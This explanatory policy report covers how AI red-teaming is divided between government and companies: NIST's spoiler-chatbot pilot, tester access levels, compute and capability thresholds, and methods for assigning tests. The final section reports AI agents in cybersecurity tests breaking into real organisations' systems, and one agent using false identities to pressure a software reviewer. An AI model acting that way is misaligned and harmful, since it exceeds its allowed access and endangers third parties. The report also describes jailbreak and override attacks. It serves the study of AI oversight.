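# Dividing the red-teaming of AI models between mandatory government testing and company testing

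## What red-teaming is and who can do it

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully, or to get past the safeguards around it, to learn what it can do and whether the safeguards hold. Red-teamers may work for the company that built the model, for a government, or for a private body separate from both. The name comes from the armed forces and computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or computer security background, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

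The term "red-teaming" is still loosely defined. President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers almost any organised search for faults. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry practice and the research literature and found no agreement on what the term covers. They warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The significance of a company's claim to have red-teamed a model therefore depends largely on what the testers did.

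### One test from start to finish

In September and October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, had members of the public attack a set of chatbots as part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). In one of the pilot's three scenarios, developers submitted chatbots that were supposed to know a TV series well and discuss it freely up to the episode a viewer had reached, without revealing anything that happened later. Five organisations submitted seven applications across all the scenarios, according to NIST's report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

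*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) used TV spoilers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological materials, that a chatbot might make easier to get. NIST could then study how people extract guarded information without anyone handling dangerous material. The chatbot had to provide information on request about episodes up to a cutoff, and withhold anything about later ones, however the user asked. It could therefore fail either by revealing a spoiler or by refusing to discuss episodes the viewer had already seen.

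Testers could only type messages and read replies. NIST connected to each application through an online interface and could not inspect the underlying model. Developers had to reset the system to the same starting state for every session, so that one attacker's messages could not make the chatbot easier for the next attacker to manipulate.

In the scripted part of the testing, NIST (2025) asked for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, then for Chandler's love interests, then for Monica's. These two characters get together straight after the cutoff, so a full answer to either of the later questions breaks the rule. The red-teaming itself needed people, whom the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). In a briefing, NIST suggested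 asking for season endings directly or indirectly, or trying to override or confuse the chatbot's protections.

Under the plan, the red-teamers submitted their attacks and trained assessors decided which had succeeded. Across the three scenarios, which also covered recipes and travel tips, the assessors found a broken rule in 185 judgements, found none in 445, and could not tell in another 111. Judging is presumably even harder when the forbidden content is virology, because few people are competent to say whether an answer is right.

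NIST combined the assessors' labels with the human testers' questionnaire answers into a risk score out of 10. One spoiler chatbot scored 2.29 on the scripted questions, 3.55 under attack and 4.29 with ordinary users. The users' own impressions of it were worse than the assessors'. This was only one application in a small pilot, but the scripted questions alone would have made it look safer than the other two tests did.

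NIST published its report in November 2025, a year after the attacks, which is a long time in this field. Its evaluations typically end with a workshop on how participants might improve their models, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*. But NIST is not a regulator, so the chatbot's developer decides whether to change it.

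### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

The spoiler exercise tested both whether the chatbot had access to the series' ending and whether a stranger could get the chatbot to reveal it. For dangerous subjects, it is better to test these separately. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example in cyberattacks or biology, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. A safeguard test measures whether those safeguards stop harmful use.

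The UK government's AI Safety Institute tested both capabilities and safeguards in its first months. To test capabilities, AI Safety Institute (2024) staff put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Separately, in work with the firm Faculty AI, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) took a couple of hours. The models are long out of date, but the findings still show why neither kind of test can replace the other, because the risk depends on both what dangerous knowledge a model has and how easily users can extract it.

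If a model with safeguards declines to answer, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse. Some developers report results only with safeguards applied, which can make a system look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). One remedy is to give testers a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse.

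Finding nothing is weak evidence in both cases. A low capability score may only mean that the testers prompted badly, and a safeguard that survives a week of attacks may still fail against other attackers or a longer effort. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published by the same UK body under its later name, the AI Security Institute, advises developers to state beforehand what a safeguard must prevent and against whom, and to retest regularly because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

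### How much the tester can see

The value of a red-teaming result depends on what the tester could access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopted a set of terms from software testing that most of the field now uses.

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, as the spoiler attackers did. One working jailbreak proves that a danger exists, but testers cannot prove that a danger is absent because they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Most current third-party evaluations nonetheless use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

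Grey-box access also lets a tester see the parts of the model's inner workings that the developer chooses to share, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The tester can use these probabilities to estimate how likely a bad answer is, even if none appears in a sample.

White-box access gives testers the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further. Testers can then compute promising attacks instead of guessing at them, and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, to see whether a dormant ability surfaces. Even with the weights, testers can learn little about the data behind the model or the company's plans for deploying it. For that, they need access to documents, code and internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. Researchers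 also draw the borders between the levels differently, with Charnock and colleagues counting fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box access and Casper and colleagues reserving it for white-box.

Companies have reasons to limit access, because an outsider with deep access could reconstruct trade secrets or leak a method for defeating the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain that risk, for instance by having testers work on site or through an interface that never releases the weights. Testers also get little time. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or rerun tests that failed.

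### Who tests, and what "mandatory" can mean

Company testing is done by the developer's own staff or by contractors it directs. Microsoft's red team had worked on more than 100 products by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). A developer can give its own testers white-box access while the model is still in training, and they can report faults directly to the engineers who will fix them. However, Kennedy and colleagues relay the complaint that in-house teams know too much about the product they are attacking and sort harms into the developer's categories rather than those users would name.

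Government testing is done by public employees or by testers whom a public body appoints and directs. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. It also wanted evaluations free of commercial pressure, since outsiders could not verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. The weakness of government testing is limited capacity. In February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers and acknowledged that it could not evaluate every released model.

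An independent evaluator is a private body, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's tests. Examples include Apollo Research and METR, a research non-profit. Independent evaluators have no model of their own to defend, but they rely on the developer for access and time. Real exercises can combine these roles. In the spoiler test, for example, NIST designed the exercise, a non-profit recruited the attackers, and developers volunteered their chatbots.

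"Mandatory testing" can refer to three different duties. Under a duty to test, the developer of the spoiler chatbot would have to attack its own product and perhaps report what it found. Under a duty to submit to another's test, it would have to give NIST or an evaluator access to the chatbot, but could release it whatever the results. Under a duty to pass, it could not release the chatbot while red-teamers could still get it to reveal endings. A duty to pass also needs an agreed line between passing and failing, and the 111 undecided judgements in the NIST pilot suggest how hard it can be to apply one. A government may instead ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. President Trump did so in a June 2026 order that seeks up to 30 days' early access to some models but leaves the testing voluntary, as CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*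 explains.

### From voluntary commitments to a revoked order

American policy began with promises from several leading companies, which in July 2023 accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to conduct internal and external red-teaming for major public releases of models more powerful than any then available, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattack, tool use, self-replication and bias. They also agreed to publish results. Most of them already tested in-house, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, the agreement by all of them to let outside experts test before release was new.

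Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made some reporting on red-teaming compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST guidance. Before that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. During that period, the order mainly required companies to report tests rather than run them, so a company that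 had run no such tests had no results to send. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, noted that there was still no common standard for the tests when reporting began in January 2024, which must have made different companies' results hard to compare.

The UK launched a government testing body, the AI Safety Institute, at the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* reported that Vice-President Kamala Harris used her visit to the summit on 1 November to announce an American counterpart inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) assigned the US institute to develop testing standards and provide places to test. Neither body had power over model releases. The British founders stated that their institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system "safe" and would take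 no responsibility for release decisions.

Both institutes worked by agreement with the developers. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to MeriTalk. That August, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

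President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, and the federal reporting duty lost its basis. On 14 February the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The American agreements remained in place after the revocation. By May 2026 the US body, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), had renegotiated them and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

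When an AI model might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, governments and companies have to decide who should test what, and whether a bad result should lead to a published report, a fix or a halt to the release.

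## How models are sorted by risk level

No testing body can examine every released model closely, so every scheme needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. The rules in use are based on the computing power behind a model, the size of the company, what the model can do, or the kind of harm it might cause. Four texts combine these criteria in different ways: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 (a state law signed in September 2025), a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, and Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), under which President Trump seeks early access to some models.

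### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP. The developer does this calculation itself, and can do it before training begins.

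A model of that size would fall just inside the strictest part of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model still poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

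California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. President Biden's revoked order used the same figure. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* likewise describes the count as cumulative, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it through updates.

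The rule is looser for a company that modifies somebody else's model. SB 53 treats a company as a "frontier developer" only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold. So a firm that downloads a very large open model and uses 10^24 operations to train it to hack seems to have no duties under the law. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for modified models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

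SB 53's definition also does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can gain some of the larger one's abilities, but the compute used for the larger one apparently does not count toward the small model's total.

The best evidence on how well the 10^26 line fits current models comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so SB 53's inclusive way of counting doesn't put these models over the line. Most of the year's Claude models therefore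 fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model, and the reports it requires at release don't apply to them.

Anthropic presumably remains subject to the law because of its largest models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the thread, pointed out that Kaplan's wording is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that training improvements in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, 10^26 operations could now match a model that once took 3 × 10^26. Whatever the exact figure, any fixed threshold will exempt increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

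Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's figure. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26, and projected that about 30 would follow if trends held. But Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so such counts may be too.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, worries instead that a low threshold will cover too many companies. In October 2026 he criticized a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The next month he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes'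 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

The size of that gap is doubtful. Transformer's earlier article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* found that xAI was the only company anyone suggested had completed a training run of 10^27 operations, and other estimates put that run closer to 10^26. Such a large run would tie up a company's chips for months, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models. Kaplan's figures also put most of a leading company's 2026 models at less than a tenth of the level Sacks gave. Sacks has a better point about the cost to small developers, and some schemes try to limit that cost by also looking at a company's finances.

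### Revenue and research spending

SB 53 imposes some duties on every developer above the compute threshold and more on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

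Anthropic (2026) proposes duties only for companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would be exempt, however large its model.

Revenue is easy to check, because accountants already audit it and a company knows its figure soon after the year ends. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and the previous year's figure can be out of date. A laboratory that opens in January with $2 billion from investors could release a dangerous model in December and have only the lighter duties under SB 53, because it had no revenue the year before. Anthropic's spending test would cover the laboratory once its research budget passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue test requires someone to decide how much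 of a search engine's income, for example, comes from AI.

SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if that computing would have cost more than $100 million at market prices when training started. The developer assessed this cost. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of the same size costs less, so a later model could fall outside such a rule without being less capable.

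All of these money tests exist mainly to spare small companies the expense of compliance. They make sense as a measure of danger only if small companies cannot build dangerous models. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

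### Measured capability

Executive Order 14409 is the only one of the four texts that makes capability its main test. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order sets no FLOP or revenue threshold, so a small model from an unknown firm could qualify.

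The public does not know where the threshold is. IAPS, a think tank, noted that the order does not specify which factors will set it or how much the government will disclose. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to be run as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but officials only have to share their assessments "as appropriate". According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn its result.

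If the test questions and results are secret, companies cannot train a model to do well or badly on the questions, and hackers cannot use the results to choose a model. But if the threshold is also secret, developers cannot plan around it.

Testers also cannot give a model a capability score until the model exists. The score can be too low if they prompt the model poorly, or too high if the model does well on a benchmark but struggles with a real network. It applies only to the version they tested, with the tools they gave it.

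Developers could measure something closer to capability during training, such as pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given milestone.

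Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when training methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it would not change if a model became a better hacker during that stage.

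### Type of risk

The type of risk determines what testers look for and which failures count. Legislators or officials choose the risk categories in advance, and the main mistake they can make is leaving out a harm. Their choice can also depend on how severe a harm must be before the law applies.

SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

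- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition, read literally, leaves out a cyberattack in which a human criminal directs the model at every step. Anthropic's proposal does not limit its category of "offensive cyber operations" in this way. It also covers biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The executive order's threshold depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not reach it.

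SB 53's high bar for harm has already affected what developers must report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

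### Four models under four schemes

Four invented models show how differently the schemes work in practice.

The first model is the flagship of a large developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, all from AI. The developer trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it is very good at hacking. The second model comes from a start-up that trained it with 2 × 10^26 operations. The start-up earned $30 million last year and spends $600 million a year on research, and its model is mediocre at hacking. The third is a small model that a firm with $5 million in revenue trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The firm trained it entirely to find and exploit software flaws, and it is as good at this as the flagship.

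The fourth is an updated version of the large developer's mid-range model. The original took 7 × 10^25 operations to train, and the developer tested it before release. The developer has since added 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, mostly on programming, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The table places the flagship and the small hacking model above the NSA's threshold, and the start-up's model and the original mid-range model below it. These placements are assumptions because the threshold is secret.

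| Model | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's flagship | Covered | Covered, with full duties | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up's large model | Covered | Covered, with lighter duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small model strong at hacking | Not covered, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if the NSA tests it |
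| Updated mid-range model | Covered before and after the update | Covered only after the update | Covered before and after the update | Unknown until the NSA tests it again |

Only the flagship falls under all four schemes. In a criminal's hands, the small hacking model is as dangerous as the flagship, but only the executive order covers it automatically, and only if the NSA gets to test it. If the small model specialised in virology instead, none of the four schemes would cover it automatically.

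Under SB 53, the updated model's classification depends on the amount of extra training, not on what the model learned. If the developer had used 2 × 10^25 operations instead of 4 × 10^25, the total would have been 9 × 10^25 and the model would have stayed below the threshold, even if it had become just as good at hacking. The new skill would count toward the executive order's threshold, but only after another test.

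### Compute as a first filter

Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a capability threshold is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rules require testing it. Although the NSA can benchmark a model already on the market, under the order's voluntary framework it needs the developer to provide access before release. A small firm that does not realise how well its model can hack has little reason to come forward. A government could require every developer to run the benchmark, but that would place a duty on many firms with harmless models.

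A compute threshold avoids this circularity because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they train a model. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. On the third, outside estimates are unreliable, but an inspector with access to a company's records could probably verify the figure.

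But the department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. Even if better training methods make the 10^26 threshold obsolete, it will stay in force until legislators change it.

People also disagree about what Anthropic's figures mean for rules based on compute. backslashN, who started the forum thread, called them "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models may soon need less compute than the agreements would track. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If those capabilities appear first in the largest models, a compute threshold will still cover the first model to have them, though it may miss models that later reach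 the same capabilities with less compute. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Anthropic's proposal keeps a compute threshold for now, but the company expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time and says a capability threshold may then make sense. The two could also be combined, with compute determining which developers must run a short capability test and the result determining which models need a longer, more expensive one. The compute threshold could then be set fairly low so that fewer dangerous models go untested, since harmless models above it would need only the short test. Sacks's objection would be much weaker if the short test were cheap.

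The EU AI Act has some of this flexibility, since a developer can contest the presumption above 10^25 FLOP and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. But the Commission would first need a reason to look at the small hacking model. To find such models, a government would have to test some that no developer had submitted, for instance by sampling those already on the market.

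## How to decide who runs which test

Once a rule has selected a model for testing, someone has to decide who runs each test. Government officials might be the right testers for one risk and the developer's staff for another. Two papers set out methods for deciding this, one based on how other industries divide the work and the other on the skills and access each test requires.

### Lessons from nine regulated industries

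*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studies nine cases of checks on companies' products, accounts or security. They include checks on aircraft, medical software, nuclear plants' cybersecurity, radio devices, company accounts and credit ratings. Eight of the cases are American, and the ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each case, the paper records who designed the checks, who collected the evidence and who judged it. In red-teaming, those jobs would be planning the attacks, carrying them out and deciding which ones worked. Different people can do each job, as in NIST's spoiler exercise.

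The paper compares four kinds of tester. Public bodies answer to the public and can see classified material, but they are slow to add staff. Specialists appointed by a public body have a reason to be careful, because that body decides whether to rehire them. Testers chosen by the company have a reason to be lenient, because the company decides whether to rehire them. The company's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

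The method has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the test is. It is critical if the product could badly hurt outsiders, if nobody understands the risk well, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the testers will see sensitive information. Critical tests should go to a public body or to specialists it appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to run the test efficiently, or could build them. This matters more when a test is not critical. A large number of tests favours private firms, provided the work doesn't require sensitive information.
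3. Choose the kind of tester whose strengths fit those answers.

Aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity score high on the first step, and only a few companies operate in each market, so regulators do much of the checking themselves. Radio devices are numerous and mostly harmless, so private laboratories test them and public bodies check the laboratories.

For AI, the method divides testing between government and companies. The table lists the paper's recommendations and the staff each check might need per model within one to three years if the risks prove high.

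| Check | Who should run it | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Company governance, such as risk management | Private auditors under public oversight | 1–3 people for up to 8 weeks |
| Security against theft and intrusion | Mostly private auditors under public oversight | 2–5 people for a month |
| Standard benchmarks with black-box access | Private evaluators under public oversight | 1–5 people for a week |
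| Red-teaming for critical risks with grey-box or white-box access | Public bodies and specialists they appoint | 10–100 people for a month |

The staffing figures are informed guesses, based on answers from 11 people at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. Even so, the gap is large, with the smallest deep red-team exercise needing ten people for a month and the largest benchmark needing five for a week.

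Stein and colleagues also estimated the total staff a government would need by scaling from existing regulators. They counted about 1,800 people doing comparable work at the US Federal Aviation Administration for an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 people per billion dollars. At that ratio, the American AI industry of 2024, with $25 billion in revenue, would need about 720. Scaling from medical device regulation gave 100 to 200 people, and scaling from nuclear cybersecurity regulation gave 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the US or EU may need hundreds of public staff.

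The paper calls this a first, simplistic estimate, and scaling it by revenue is odd because if AI companies doubled their sales without releasing more models, the estimate would double even though the testers would have no more work.

The case studies describe who checks what but don't measure whether the checks work, which is a deeper problem. The paper also scored each industry from 1 to 3 on seven conditions, using rough stand-ins such as salaries and the number of news stories. Company accounts averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending mainly on how dangerous it turns out to be. Somebody who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore use the same method to justify leaving most of the testing to private firms.

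The right split can also change over time. In several of the industries, regulators learned from doing the checks themselves, wrote better standards and later handed some of the work to private auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, the paper's 2025 revision, still recommends that public bodies run the critical tests for now.

### Are there enough tests to need private assessors?

The second step depends partly on how many tests there are. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law under which the government would test the most capable models before release. Private assessors certified by CAISI would also periodically examine large developers on matters such as internal deployment and security.

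In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) questions whether private assessors are needed. Governments use them when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as in FedRAMP, the US security scheme for cloud services. But only about five companies develop frontier models. Khan argues that a government team might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and easier to keep independent because the companies it assessed would not be paying it. It could also work more closely with classified information.

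Khan also gives the main reply, that the volume could grow as model versions and internal deployments multiply. The count of five developers leaves out much of this volume. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report on its testing incidents mentions at least six recent Claude models and an internal research model.

As a rough estimate, suppose a dozen testers spend a month on each threat, which is near the bottom of the range in the table. Testing one model for the four risks in Anthropic's proposal would take 48 person-months, or four full-time testers for a year. Five developers with one model each would bring that to 20 testers, and six versions of each model would bring it to 120. Testing an equal number of internal versions as well would raise the total to 240.

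That would be a large public body, but its staff would still number in the hundreds, as Stein and colleagues had in mind. So the growing number of versions does not by itself prove that private assessors are necessary. A government could also reduce the work by exempting small updates, and in its blueprint OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for retesting. The case for private help is stronger for quick tests that need constant repetition, such as trying new jailbreaks whenever a safeguard changes.

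Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so has an interest in the outcome, wants the system to rely mainly on third-party evaluators, with the government setting the terms and acting on the findings. Khan considers a hybrid reasonable, a less absolute position than the volume argument suggests, but she thinks OpenAI should have justified making private assessment the default.

### Who should write the test

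*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who should write a test before anyone runs it. Writing a test includes choosing the questions, how to get answers from the model and how to score them. The paper considers four arrangements: a government institute writes the test alone, a government institute writes it with contracted experts, an outside group writes it independently with a grant from a government or company, or a company writes its own.

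The method first rules out anyone who can't run the test. Some tests require rare expertise, security clearances, a lot of money or deep access to the model. Testers need more access if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because users could then retrain the model for harmful purposes, and testers must be able to try the same thing.

The next step is to choose the most suitable of the capable candidates. Thurnherr and colleagues ask who would produce a working test fastest, and who is independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, they also ask whether a public body could detect a test that doesn't work, and how long that would take. This is a useful addition to Stein and colleagues' method, because a biased test writer does less damage if others can check the work. An outside virologist can read a company's biology questions and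 tell if they are too easy. A method that works only on the internals of one company's model would be much harder to check.

The paper's examples show that a single risk can require tests written by different groups. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may require classified knowledge and white-box access, so a government institute should write it. But a model might also help a would-be attacker by explaining published biology. Researchers can study this through human uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people with a relevant task. Much of that work needs no clearance. For these studies and for black-box tests of cyberattack, the paper recommends that public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to write tests that others can verify.

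The two methods differ mainly in what they consider first. Stein and colleagues start with how critical a test is, which can assign work to a government that cannot yet do it. They accept this and advise public bodies to build the expertise by running tests. Thurnherr and colleagues start with who is capable today. That gets a test written sooner, but today's most capable candidate will often be the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers control access to their models, so the company also decides who else can test them. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require companies to share access, or negotiate it on behalf of outside evaluators.

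### When the test itself is dangerous

Neither method has a criterion for harm a test might cause while running. In the summer of 2026, it became clear that cybersecurity tests need one.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests used an environment from Irregular, a private evaluation firm. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had a live internet connection, although Anthropic had told the models that it had none. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

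In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a test built by the same partner. Irregular discovered a similar case at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI's models had been given internet access by mistake and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

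Britain's government testers also had an incident on their own systems. The UK institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

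Unlike Irregular, the UK institute had opened the internet connection on purpose, because real attackers have one. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as cybersecurity testers commonly do. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the team was relying on general security monitoring, and nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself.

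These incidents happened in an OpenAI test, in a private contractor's environment and at a government institute, so neither hacking expertise nor being public or private guaranteed that a host was safe. A suitable host needs a sealed environment, someone monitoring the test who can stop it immediately, and a plan for handling an escape.

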